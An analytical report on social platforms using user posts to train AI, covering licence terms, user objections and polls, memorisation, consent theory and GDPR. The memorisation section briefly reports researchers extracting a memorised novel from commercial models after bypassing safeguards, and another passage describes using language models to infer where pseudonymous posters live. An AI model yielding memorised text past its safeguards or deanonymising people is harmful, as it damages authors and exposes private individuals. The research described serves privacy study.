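# AI training on user posts: why users object, and whether notices and opt-outs reduce distrust

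## How a post becomes training data

Social networks, forums and image-sharing sites increasingly use the text, images, audio and video that people post to build generative AI, software that produces these kinds of content on request. Companies build it by training a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts a large body of example data. User posts supply some of those examples. Surfshark's *AI training on social media* (2026), a study by a company that sells privacy software, checked ten of the most popular platforms and found that eight use their users' data to train AI by default.

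Users often learn late that their posts are being used to train AI. *Your Data Is Being Used to Train AI* (Rumage, 2026) reports that the news typically comes out when somebody notices a change in a privacy policy and alerts the media. Many users object once they know. Platforms have responded with notices, settings and objection forms, but it is not obvious that these make users more trusting. A notice can reassure people, or it can alert them to a practice they dislike.

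### Three routes into a model

Suppose a woman posts a captioned photo of a heron to a public account. The post can become training data in three ways. The platform can train a model on it, the platform can license it to an AI company along with the rest of its archive, or an outsider can copy it from the page.

A photo becomes training data in the fewest steps when the platform itself does the training. Software collects the photo in bulk with everything else that qualifies, and nobody has to look at it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says the steps that follow include removing duplicates and low-quality items and de-identifying some of the data. It says it trains on trillions of tokens, which are small pieces of data such as part of a word, part of an image or a few milliseconds of video.

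A language model learns from the caption by predicting the next token. Given "Heron waiting for the chip", it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training software adjusts the model's numbers slightly to make "shop" more likely. An image model learns from the picture and the caption together; PPC Land quotes Meta's description of models that learn from "billions of images and their text captions". A single post has almost no effect on the model. The finished model consists of numbers, not photo files, although Rumage notes that models sometimes memorise pieces of their training data.

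According to Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023), the company trained the AI features it announced that September partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts, including photos. X, formerly Twitter, states that it may share public posts with xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, to train xAI's chatbot Grok and other generative models.

A platform can also sell access to its archive through contracts to which its users are not parties. Reddit signed contracts with Google and OpenAI in 2024, reportedly worth $203 million, and Surfshark found no way for a Reddit user to opt out. In November 2024, X revised its privacy policy to allow similar deals, letting outside "collaborators" train on user data. Unless the user opts out, recipients may in some instances use the data for "their own independent purposes", including AI training, according to the policy wording archived in ConductAtlas' *Third-Party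 Collaborator AI Training Data Sharing*. Morris (2024) compared the change to Reddit's licensing and noted that X's advertising income had fallen sharply since Musk bought the company.

An outside party can scrape public posts, including photos, without a contract by running a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves what it finds. X's terms of 15 November 2024, which appear in its *California Terms of Service Report* (2025), prohibit "crawling or scraping the Services in any form" without written consent and set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that a rule-breaker views or collects in a day. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, linked these damages to a dismissed lawsuit in which X had sued a non-profit research group for scraping public posts. The ban therefore affects researchers as well as AI companies. A website's owner can also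 ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, but the people who post on the site don't control that file.

Meta draws on all three kinds of source: posts from its own products, licensed datasets and publicly available data. A photo can reach the same model by more than one path. If a local newspaper reprints the heron photo on its site, a crawler may collect it even if the photographer has opted out on Instagram.

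### What the licence permits

Copyright in the photo belongs to the woman who took it, so a platform needs her permission even to show it to her friends. She gives that permission in the content licence, which is part of the terms of service, the contract she accepts to use the platform. X's licence of 15 November 2024 is a useful example because it is broad and explicitly mentions AI training.

Under the clause, she keeps ownership of the photo and grants X a "worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free license (with the right to sublicense)". "Worldwide" means the license has no territorial limit. "Non-exclusive" means she can still sell the same picture to a calendar publisher or license it to a rival AI company. "Royalty-free" means X owes her nothing for using the photo, and she agrees further down that access to the service is "sufficient compensation".

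The verbs that follow include use, copy, process, adapt, modify, publish and distribute. A platform needs most of these rights for ordinary work, such as copying a photo to its servers, shrinking it for phone screens and showing it in other people's feeds. The same verbs also describe preparing a training set, in which software copies pictures, resizes them and cuts them into tokens. The rights extend to media and distribution methods "now known or later developed", so they can apply to technology that did not exist when she posted the heron.

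Unlike X's terms of September 2023, this text includes the words "for any purpose" and explicitly says that the licence covers "training of our machine learning and artificial intelligence models", generative or otherwise. Maruf reported in *X changed its terms of service to let its AI train* that users quickly noticed the mention of AI training.

The right to sublicense matters most for the archive deals. X could train its own model on the heron photo without this right, but needs it to authorise another company to do so, on terms that X sets. The permissions X itself grants are narrower. The licence it offers software developers for the use of posts and the right customers receive under its master licence agreement are both revocable and non-sublicensable, so neither developers nor customers can license the photo to others.

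The clause has no end date. It does not contain the words "perpetual" or "irrevocable", but the licence continues after a user closes her account, because X states elsewhere in the terms that they survive deactivation. The user also warrants that she holds every right and consent needed to grant the licence. That is easy to warrant for a photo she took of a heron, but harder for a wedding portrait by a hired photographer, who may well own the copyright and never have heard of the clause.

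X has since widened the licence. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reported that the January 2026 terms extended "Content" to users' prompts to Grok and its answers. The version dated 9 October 2026, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Content License Including AI Training*, keeps the wording on AI training and adds "anything referenced therein" to what the licence covers. X's own summary of the October changes, *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), has no entry for the AI licence.

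People often confuse the licence with the privacy policy and the account setting. The licence gives the company permission to use what a user posts. The privacy policy describes what the company does with personal information, including much that the user never wrote, such as records of what she liked and when. If she opts out through an account setting, the company agrees not to train on her posts, but the licence doesn't change.

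X introduced its privacy policy wording on AI training, its switch and its explicit licence at different times. Fortune (2023) quoted the wording from a version of the policy that X announced in August 2023. The switch followed on 16 July 2024, according to the FDPIC, the Swiss data protection regulator, which described the use of posts for Grok as the default. The explicit licence, the clause that caused the outcry, came in November 2024, more than a year after X had announced the practice.

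### Public posts, private posts and chatbot conversations

Most of the companies' promises depend on whether a post is public (visible to anyone) or private (restricted to an audience the user has approved). Meta's *Building AI Technology for the UK in a Responsible and Transparent Way* (2024) lists public posts, comments, photos and captions from adults' accounts as training material. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) confirms that Meta's training in the EU excludes private posts. Meta also excludes private messages, except that it may train on those that someone in the conversation chooses to share with its AI features, an exception it added to its announcements in March 2026. On X, users can keep their posts out of Grok's training by protecting them.

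These limits come from company policy. X's licence, at least in the version for users outside Europe, covers anything a person submits, posts or displays, with no exception for protected accounts. TikTok, Pinterest and LinkedIn promise less. According to Surfshark, they reserve the right to use private as well as public data, and TikTok reportedly analyses private videos and even unsaved drafts.

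A public post can also include information about other people. In passages that PPC Land quotes, Meta acknowledges that it may process information about people who have no account if they appear in someone else's photo or caption. Some of them may be children, even though Meta excludes the accounts of under-18s in the EU and the UK from training.

Model builders want posts because people write differently on social media than they do in books or news articles. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) cites dialect, colloquialisms, "hyper-local knowledge" and the ways different countries use humour and sarcasm. The heron caption has a little of each. X hopes to improve Grok's grasp of human language and its sense of humour. It collects reposts and other engagement along with the posts, which gives a developer some indication of what readers liked. Both companies have an interest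 in making this case, and neither says how much the posts improve its models. However, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group critical of the practice, supports the general point in its guide *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), which says that AI tools built on language models tend to become more accurate and useful the more information they train on.

Conversations with a chatbot are a separate kind of data from public posts, although the controls look much the same. ChatGPT has a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone", Claude has "Help improve Claude", and on X a single checkbox covers both public posts and chats with Grok. The user never published the conversation. She typed it to one company, often with details she would not put in a post, and an outsider's crawler ordinarily cannot reach it. She also knew that she was using an AI product,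 unlike someone who posted a picture of a heron in 2015. For that reason, Rumage expects chatbot users to be less surprised by AI training than social media users.

### What the main platforms do now

Practice varies by platform and, for some of them, by country. As of 2026 the position was as follows.

| Platform | What is used | Default | Can a user refuse? | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
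| Meta (Facebook, Instagram) | Public posts, including photos and comments; interactions with Meta's AI features | On | EU and UK: yes, by objection form. US: no, short of making posts private | Meta, March; Rumage, April; Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, October |
| X | Public posts, engagement, profiles and live audio; chats with Grok | On | Yes, by a setting or by protecting the account | X, June |
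| LinkedIn | Public and private user data | On | Yes, by a setting | Rumage, April; Surfshark, May |
| Reddit | Forum discussions, also licensed to Google and OpenAI | On | No | Surfshark, May |
| TikTok | Public and private user data | On | By request form, which TikTok may decline where no law obliges it | Surfshark, May |
| Pinterest | Public and private user data | On | Yes, by a setting | Surfshark, May |
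| Discord | Nothing, by its own statement | Off | No need | Surfshark, May |

The Meta row omits a disagreement about who could use the company's objection form. Surfshark reported in May that people in any country could submit it, though Meta might not have to comply. In October Cole, a journalist with American accounts, could see the option to object only when she routed her connection through Europe, and the form then returned an error.

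### Choices, notices and what researchers measure

Under an opt-out rule, a company uses people's data unless they take a step to refuse, while under an opt-in rule it needs them to take a step to agree. Both rules give users the same choice, but they differ in what happens to people who do nothing, and a large platform can have many such people. X, LinkedIn and Pinterest have opt-outs, as does Meta in Europe. Reddit offers neither an opt-out nor an opt-in.

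A data-use disclosure, or notice, is any statement by a company to users that their data will be used, and for what. It may or may not offer a choice. In April 2025 Meta began sending EU users notifications, in its apps and by email, that described the training and linked to the objection form. X announced its 2024 changes with a banner, a prompt in the app and a blog post, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2024). The post mentioned new AI language in the privacy policy and directed readers to the Grok setting, but did not mention the new AI wording in the content licence. According to the post, users who continued to use X after 15 November would be agreeing to the new terms.

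Researchers can test whether a notice or a choice makes a difference by measuring stated trust, willingness to share, and behaviour. Stated trust is how much survey respondents say they trust a company; distrust here means expecting a company to use one's data against one's wishes or interests. Willingness to share is what people say they would disclose, often in answer to a hypothetical question. Behaviour is what people do, such as posting less, changing a setting, deleting old photos or closing an account.

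People's distrust, intentions and behaviour can differ without anyone lying. The woman in Leeds might say in a survey that she distrusts the platform and plans to stop posting pictures there, then post another picture of a heron on Saturday because her friends are there. A count of closed accounts would miss her distrust, and a survey alone would be a poor guide to what she would do.

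## What users object to, and which risks are real

People object to AI training on their posts for different reasons, and a remedy for one complaint may do nothing for another. For example, a photographer who fears that a model will reveal where she lives wants better privacy protection, but one who fears losing customers to an image generator may not care about privacy.

### Five objections

The simplest complaint is that companies didn't ask users for permission. This is central to the case against Meta made by noyb, a privacy organisation chaired by the campaigner Max Schrems. Its *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) argues that Meta should have sought consent. Meta relied instead on legitimate interest, a ground in EU data protection law for using personal data without consent if the user's rights do not outweigh the company's interest. People who make this complaint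 don't necessarily dislike AI, and some might have agreed if asked.

Other people complain that training is a different use from the one they posted for. Forbrukerrådet (2025), the Norwegian Consumer Council, told Meta that people who shared data earlier "could not have had reasonable expectations" of AI training. This objection is strongest for old posts. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026), which is investigating OpenAI and X, says training must respect people's expectations, but that these may shift over time. Someone who joins Instagram today, after years of news coverage about AI training, has less reason to be surprised than someone who joined in 2012.

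Users who fear exposure worry about what a model might reveal. The German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) warns in *Digital Omnibus* (2026) that data can no longer be deleted after AI training and "can be reproduced indefinitely". Exposure could hurt people who post under a pseudonym most. Krsek, Ye and colleagues point out in *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026) that many of them use Reddit to ask about mental health or a failing relationship because they think nobody can tell who they are.

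Artists, writers and programmers also object that their unpaid work helps train a product that competes with them. Schrems makes a related complaint that other users can share, which is that Meta gets a competitive advantage over AI companies that have no social network to draw on.

Finally, some people object to AI imitating them. Artists usually object to it copying their style, while people who have posted selfies may object to it copying their faces.

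It is hard to say how many people hold each objection, because pollsters tend to ask whether people mind and not why.

### The noyb survey and other polls

The figure journalists quote most often comes from a survey that noyb commissioned from the Gallup Institute. According to noyb's *Meta KI-Training* (2025), Gallup surveyed 1,000 people in Germany aged 16 or over who used Facebook or Instagram at least once a month. It questioned them through its own online panel in June 2025, shortly after Meta began training on Europeans' posts. Only 7% wanted the platforms to use their data for AI training, 66% did not, and 27% did not care. Women were more opposed than men (76% compared with 55%), but age made little difference.

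The share of respondents who had not heard that the training had begun was also 27%. The other 73% had heard, but only about 40% of Instagram users remembered reading Meta's notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered reading its email, so many people must have learned of the training elsewhere.

Summaries of these results have been imprecise. noyb's own press release describes the 73% as both "almost 75%" and "almost two thirds", and DecisionMarketing's *Only 7% of Meta users agree with AI data grab policy* repeated the lower figure. The release also says that 68.5 million people in the EU never heard about the change. That figure assumes the whole EU resembles Germany, and even then 27% of the 274 million users it cites would be 74 million. Its claim that awareness "drastically rises with age" holds only for remembering the Facebook email, which 21% of the youngest group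 and 48% of the over-60s did. The over-60s were the least likely to know about the training itself.

noyb had a stake in the answer. It had already sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and was considering a class action, in which it reckoned damages of €500 per user would come to about €137 billion. That doesn't make the survey wrong, but three features of the questionnaire probably pushed the 7% down:

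- Respondents could say that they wanted the training, did not want it or did not care. Somebody who would tolerate it had no obvious box to tick, so the 7% is not the share who would have agreed if Meta had asked.
- The opinion question came last, after questions that told people about the training and asked whether they had read Meta's notices.
- Gallup asked about "my data", not public posts. Some respondents may have had private messages in mind, which Meta mostly excludes.

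Even if every indifferent respondent had accepted AI training on user posts, opponents would still have outnumbered everyone else by about two to one.

Polls conducted independently of lawsuits also find widespread unease, though their questions are vaguer. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *2024-2025 Public Opinion Research on Privacy Issues* (2025) describes a telephone survey of 1,500 Canadians in February and March 2025. In it, 88% were at least somewhat concerned about companies using their personal information to train AI, and 42% were extremely concerned. Concern was about as common over the sale or sharing of their data (92%), marketing profiles (91%), and automated or other decisions on jobs, loans and insurance (87%). Canadians seem to dislike nearly every commercial use of their data, and AI training does not stand out. Only 12% trusted social media companies to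 protect their personal information, compared with 77% for banks.

In the Canadian survey, 52% of respondents said they had deleted or stopped using an account because of privacy concerns, and 75% said they had adjusted the privacy settings on a social media account. These figures are self-reported and cover any privacy concern over any period, so they don't show how many people left a platform over AI training.

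More recent polls have the same limitation. Advanced Television's *Consumers uneasy about AI data use* (2026) reported that 59% of consumers were uncomfortable with their data being used to train AI models. The figure comes from a report by MIT Technology Review Insights in partnership with Usercentrics, which sells privacy technology and gains from such findings. Quinnipiac University (2026), which has no such interest, found in March that 76% of American adults thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, up from 73% in April 2025. That complaint is about openness, and someone who makes it could still be happy to share their photos.

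I would put more weight on the direction of these polls than on any one percentage.

### What people write when nobody asks

Comments on social media avoid the problem of leading questions, since people choose their own subject. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, searched 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints about harm from AI. A language model picked out about 575,000 and sorted them into categories, one of which was "model training data consent violations". The categories closest to the five objections are these:

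| Category | Posts | Share of the 575,000 | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of personal information | 36,045 | 6.3% | Fear that private chats with an AI tool will leak |
| Job displacement | 24,336 | 4.2% | Automation of people's work |
| Deepfakes | 14,929 | 2.6% | Fake intimate images |
| Training without consent | 8,091 | 1.4% | Discovery that a company trains on one's data |
| Imitation of artistic style | 5,847 | 1.0% | Artists whose work a model can mimic |

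One user had just discovered that a platform had supplied two years of posts and comments for training. Another planned to leave an email provider after 20 years. A third wondered whether the filters that artists put on their pictures would also protect a CV. Several complained that it was hard to refuse.

The 1.4% does not mean that few people mind. Everyday frustration with AI products accounts for 45% of the posts, far more than any other category. The filter also excluded posts that complained only about corporate policies in general, which probably removed some of the anger at new terms of service. On the other hand, three in ten of the selected posts that the researchers checked were not about AI harms. During the study, all five authors worked at Google, one of the companies that pay Reddit for its archive.

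People also seem to worry more about what they type to a chatbot than about what they publish. In the table, posts about exposure outnumber posts about training consent by more than four to one, and the exposure posts often involve situations like someone having used a chatbot as a therapist.

The results of *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) look more positive. The study used a language model to classify 230,576 Reddit posts about generative AI from November 2022 to June 2025. The model labelled 31% as expressing trust, 26% as expressing distrust and 41% as expressing neither. Posts expressing trust modestly outnumbered those expressing distrust throughout the period.

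However, these posts are mostly about whether the tools work. Posters most often cited competence and familiarity as reasons for trust, and unreliable or incompetent answers as reasons for distrust. A person can trust ChatGPT to explain physics homework and still resent how OpenAI obtained its training data. The posts also came from 39 forums about AI and related technology, including those for ChatGPT and OpenAI, where enthusiasts gather. The balance is different among the general public, where YouGov (2026) found in February that 58% of Americans trusted AI little or not at all.

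I would not rely on the five-point lead, because distrust was ahead by 979 posts to 812 in the 2,227 posts that human annotators labelled. The two sets are not strictly comparable, though, since the researchers dropped posts on which the annotators could not agree.

Trust seems to vary with occupation. It exceeded distrust among business leaders, academics and software developers, while distrust exceeded trust among AI ethicists, journalists and people who wrote as members of the general public.

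### How a model memorises a passage

Whether a model can expose somebody's post is a factual question, unlike most of the other objections. Training a model to predict the heron caption usually teaches it something general, such as that "chip" often comes before "shop". But memorisation occurs when training fits the model's numbers so closely to one passage that the model can reproduce it.

A fairly small increase in the probability of each token can make a model much more likely to reproduce a whole passage, because the passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.5, the chance of producing all 50 in a row is about one in a quadrillion. At 0.9 it is about one in 194, and at 0.99 it is 61%.

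Nicholas Carlini and colleagues set out the usual way to measure memorization in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). The tester gives the model the first part of a passage known to be in the training data and checks whether it continues with the exact words of the second part, commonly 50 tokens. If it does, the passage counts as extractable. Newer versions calculate the probability of the exact continuation instead, because chatbots usually pick among likely tokens at random and an attacker can try many times. If that probability is one in 194, an attacker has an even chance of success after about 134 attempts.

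This test can overstate or understate the risk. It assumes the attacker has the first half of the passage, which a stranger might not, and it misses cases where a model outputs somebody's address in different words. It also requires knowing what was in the training data. If an outsider fails to extract a post from one of Meta's models, the reason may be that Meta never trained on it.

Repetition makes memorisation much more likely. Training on a caption once adjusts the model slightly, and later examples can largely overwrite that adjustment, but each repetition reinforces it. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (2022), Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found that, on average, models generated a sequence that occurred ten times in the data about a thousand times as often as one that occurred once.

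Models can also memorize only a limited amount. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues estimated a capacity of roughly 3.6 bits for each of a model's internal numbers. A model with 8 billion of these numbers could then hold about 29 billion bits. If its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, that would average about 0.002 bits per token, or a tenth of a bit for a 50-token caption, while recording a single coin toss takes a whole bit. The model does not divide its capacity evenly, so it can hold some passages word for word and almost nothing of most others.

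Measurements on books are consistent with this. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested models whose internal numbers are public and found that even the largest did not memorise most books, but one, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised a few famous ones almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues showed in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026) that safeguards on commercial models do not always prevent people from extracting memorised text. They recovered about 96% of the same novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, after bypassing its safeguards, and large parts of it from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 without having to bypass any.

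Harry Potter is copied and quoted all over the web, whereas a post that appears once and gets little attention is very unlikely to be reproduced word for word by a model. The risk is higher for a joke that goes viral, or for a phone number that someone includes in every advert she posts. Meta says it removes duplicates, which should help with exact copies but can miss a reworded repost or a quotation in a news story.

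### How a model infers what a post leaves out

A stranger can also use a model to work out things the photographer never wrote down, even if the model hasn't memorised anything. The stranger pastes her public posts into a chatbot and asks where the author lives. The model has learned from other people's writing which words and places go together. A chip shop suggests Britain, a mention of a particular market may suggest Leeds, and a complaint about roadworks may narrow it down to a few streets.

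Each clue shrinks the group of people who could have written the posts. Krsek and colleagues give the example of an American woman, one of about 170 million. If she mentions that she plays tennis, the group falls to around 11 million, and her state, her age and the name of her local court reduce it much further. Multiplying the population by the share of people who fit each clue gives a rough estimate of the group's size, but clues that tend to go together, such as being 20 and being a student, narrow the group less than this suggests. Krsek and colleagues cite earlier research in which three demographic attributes identified about 83% of Americans.

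In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues asked language models to infer attributes such as location, income and sex from the comments on real Reddit profiles. The best model's first answer was right about 85% of the time. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues tried to match pseudonymous accounts to other profiles of the same people. At best, they found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. Older methods found almost none of the true matches. Some of the test subjects had publicly linked their own accounts before the researchers removed the links, so more careful people may be harder to find.

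People might post differently if they knew how identifiable their posts were. Krsek and colleagues showed 44 Reddit users comic strips in which a character sees an estimate of how identifiable a draft post is, and asked them to imagine what happened next. In 79 of 132 responses, the character avoided identification, often after editing the post. But participants were imagining a character's behavior, and they might act differently themselves when they want advice about something like a divorce.

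The more serious privacy risk for ordinary users is that someone will use a model to infer personal details from their posts. Opting out of training does little to prevent this, because anyone who can read the posts can paste them into a model that never trained on them. Making the account private helps more, since strangers then have less to copy.

### Objections that need no leak

The complaint about not being asked concerns who gets to decide, so it would apply even to a model that never reproduced a post or revealed a fact about anyone. A company might reply that a harmless use of public material needs no permission, much as nobody needs permission to learn slang by reading public posts. That reply is reasonable for one person reading one post, but weaker for a company that copies billions of posts to build a commercial product, particularly when the people who wrote them expected an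 audience of friends.

The complaint about unpaid work would also remain, although the sums are smaller than some users may imagine. Reddit's AI contracts were reportedly worth $203 million, and Rowe and colleagues put its audience at 450 million weekly users, which works out to about 45 cents each. Most users post little, so the people who write long, careful answers could fairly claim more. But even a generous payment would not compensate an illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator, because her loss comes from the competition, whether or not the company paid her.

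An image model can also imitate an artist's style without leaking any of the pictures it was trained on. It can learn what the artist's pictures have in common and generate a new one in the same style, which a filter that blocks exact copies wouldn't catch.

Harm from photos of faces is different because it often has nothing to do with training. In many of the deepfake complaints that Rowe and colleagues collected, somebody had taken a photo from the victim's account and altered it with an AI editing tool. The tool needs the photo only while editing it, so opting out of training would not have changed the fake.

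## Whether accepting the terms counts as consent

The woman in Leeds accepts a platform's terms by signing up, and accepts each update by continuing to post. That may be enough to form a contract, but it doesn't settle whether she has consented to AI training. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished a person's own decision to authorise something from a procedure that an institution treats as authorisation. A patient who signs a hospital form without reading it has completed the procedure without making that decision.

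### Testing a terms update

Accounts of consent in medicine and research differ in detail, but most require four things:

- The person knows what she is agreeing to.
- She agrees to a specific purpose.
- She is free to refuse.
- She can change her mind later.

X's update of November 2024 does poorly on the first condition. Anyone who read the new clause would have learned that it covered AI training, but hardly anyone reads terms of service. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested this in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018) by asking 543 people to join a fictitious social network. Its terms would have taken about 15 minutes to read, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 98% missed clauses that included giving up a first-born child as payment.

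The clause only partly specifies the purpose, because it names AI training but also licenses use "for any purpose", and a trained model can be used for many tasks. A woman who is happy for her caption to help Grok with Yorkshire slang may feel differently about helping to train an image generator that makes heron pictures for calendars.

A user can refuse some terms more easily than others. On X, she can switch off Grok training and keep her account, but she can't use the site without granting a licence to her posts. On Reddit, which has no opt-out, she can only stop posting. If she later changes her mind about X, she can keep future posts out of training, but the licence continues after she closes her account, and removing a post's influence from a finished model is much harder than deleting the post.

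Silence sometimes counts as consent, as when the chair of a meeting proposes moving it to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none. A platform could argue that users who don't opt out have agreed in the same way. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons argues that silence counts only if people know it will be taken as agreement, have a definite period in which to object, and can object fairly easily and without serious harm to themselves. Meta's 2025 European campaign came closer to meeting these conditions than X's switch did, since Meta announced a start date and sent out a link to a form. However, most users in noyb's survey did not remember the notices, and we can't infer that someone agreed if she never noticed she was being asked.

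### Old posts, other people and users who cannot leave

Consent is especially hard to establish for posts made before generative AI existed. Most terms allow the company to amend them, so someone who uploaded holiday pictures in 2012 did agree that the rules might change, but agreeing to unknown future changes is a very unspecific form of consent. A later update might remedy this for users who read it and stay, but not for a user who abandoned her account in 2016 and left her photos public, because she never returned to accept the new terms.

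A user also cannot consent on behalf of the people in her pictures. She can license her copyright in a wedding photo, but the guests have their own interest in what happens to their faces and names. If she posts the photo on X, she warrants that she has their consent, which moves the legal risk to her but does not inform the guests. Some of the people affected have never used the platform. Hamburg's data protection regulator, HmbBfDI, pointed out in *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024) that Meta also buys data from other companies for training. Because Meta may already have used that data, people without accounts could object only afterwards.

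Some users would lose a lot by leaving. A florist may get most of her orders through Instagram, and a migrant's relatives may all be on Facebook. In his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume mocked the idea that a poor labourer consents to his government by staying in the country. He wrote that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, although he would have to jump into the sea to leave.

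Nobody forced a florist to promote her shop on Instagram, and Meta does not owe her free advertising. But she built up her following under earlier terms, so she would lose years of work by refusing the new ones, whereas she would have lost very little by refusing at the outset. She could avoid that loss only if her customers moved with her, which she can't arrange alone. Her continued use of Instagram is therefore weak evidence that she accepts AI training, because it more likely reflects how much she values her customers.

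### The case for training without asking

Defenders of training AI on user posts have good arguments, but apart from the licence, these tend to show that platforms don't need consent rather than that users have given it.

One argument in the platform's favour is that the posts were public. A photographer who posted a picture of a heron could have restricted it to her friends, but she chose to show it to strangers. Another is that she got something in return. The platform stored her pictures for years and found an audience for them without charging her, and the licence to use them was part of the bargain. Many users would answer that they thought looking at advertisements was their side of the bargain.

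A single post also has very little effect on the trained model. A 50-token caption makes up about one part in 300 billion of a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, so its author would have trouble showing that its use harmed her or that Meta owes her money. But Meta has to justify using the whole collection, not just her caption. The caption's small effect also weakens the case for refusing an objection, because Meta could leave it out with almost no change to the model.

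A more technical argument is that asking everyone would skew the data, because the people who agree differ from those who don't. In noyb's survey, 10% of men and 4% of women wanted Meta to train on their data. If only those people opted in, and the platform had equal numbers of men and women, men would supply about 71% of the accounts. Michelle Kho and colleagues reviewed medical studies that required consent to use patients' records in *Written Informed Consent and Selection Bias in Observational Studies Using Medical Records* (2009). They found that people who consented often differed from those who did not, but in no consistent direction, which makes the bias hard to correct. An opt-out can skew the data too, though by less if few people use it, and a social network's users are already not a random sample of humanity.

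Finally, users may benefit. A model that understands Scots or Maltese humour is more useful to people in Scotland and Malta, including those who opted out. If everyone refused in the hope that others would contribute, nobody would get the better model. Societies accept this reasoning for a compulsory census, but a legislature authorises the census and confidentiality rules protect the answers, whereas a company that trains a commercial model decides for itself that the benefits justify it.

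These arguments are reasonably convincing for training on recent public posts by adults who had a real chance to refuse. They are much less convincing for a photo from 2012, a photo with a stranger in the background, or a forum post about someone's miscarriage.

### Privacy and the norms of a setting

Anyone can read the forum post, yet many people would feel that using it to build a commercial product was wrong. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, developed a theory that explains this reaction, introducing it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and expanding it in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). In her view, privacy means that information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting where people shared it, not that it stays secret or that people control every use of it.

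Five features describe any movement of information: the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Suppose a patient tells her doctor about a rash in confidence, and the doctor passes the details to a specialist. If the doctor instead sold those details to a cosmetics company, only the recipient and the terms would change, but most people would call it a breach of privacy.

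A woman who describes her miscarriage on a support forum is writing for other women who have had one, and she expects sympathy or advice in return. If a company trains a model on her post, the company also receives it and uses it for commercial purposes instead. Training also gives the heron photo a new recipient, but that change is easier to accept because the information is trivial and the person who posted it wanted strangers to see it.

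In this theory, a new practice can depart from existing norms and still be acceptable. Nissenbaum asks whether it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did, and how it affects people's freedom and the distribution of power. A model trained on a support forum to spot posts by suicidal people might be acceptable because it helps the people who use the forum, but an advertising model trained on the same posts probably would not be.

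Consent is only one possible transmission principle in this account, so some training could be acceptable without it, and other training could be unacceptable even if a buried clause permits it. The theory is harder to apply where there are no agreed norms, as on Instagram, which people use to shop, share photos and follow the news. Norms can also change. If companies train on posts for long enough, users may come to expect it, and a theory based on expectations could then justify whatever the companies have made normal. Nissenbaum's second question is meant to prevent this, but answering it requires a judgement about what social media is for, and Meta and its critics are unlikely to agree on that.

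### Consent and legitimate interest under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, and most social media posts contain some. The GDPR doesn't always require consent, though people often assume it does. A company needs only one of the six legal bases in Article 6, which are consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task and legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, confirmed in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that no basis ranks above the others.

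If a company chooses consent as its legal basis, that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must give it through a statement or a clear affirmative act. The regulation's recitals rule out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it. An update that treats continued use as agreement would not meet these conditions, and neither would any opt-out, however prominent. Companies that offer an opt-out in Europe are therefore relying on a different legal basis.

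The contract doesn't help companies much either. Meta once argued that it needed to process users' data for targeted advertising to perform its contract with them. On 9 December 2026 the EU's General Court rejected this argument, holding that personalised advertisements were not objectively indispensable to Facebook and Instagram (General Court of the European Union, *Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, 2026). AI training looks no more indispensable, since Facebook ran for many years without a chatbot.

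That leaves legitimate interest, which has a three-part test. A company must pass every part.

First, the interest must be lawful, clearly described and real, not speculative. This requirement is usually easy to satisfy, and the EDPB gives developing a conversational assistant as an example.

Next, the processing must be necessary. A regulator asks whether the company could achieve its aim just as effectively in a less intrusive way, for example with less personal data or none. If a model trained without personal data would work just as well, the company can't use personal data. How strict this test is depends on how the company describes its aim. For example, a company has less need of Facebook posts to train a general chatbot than to train one that knows how people in Cologne talk about carnival.

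The last part weighs the company's interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned. Regulators consider how sensitive the data is, how much of it the company uses, and how that use could affect people. The EDPB mentions that indiscriminate collection may make people feel watched and censor themselves. Regulators also ask whether users could reasonably expect the processing. The EDPB's list of relevant circumstances is close to Nissenbaum's: whether the data was public, what relationship the person had with the company, and what kind of service she shared it on.

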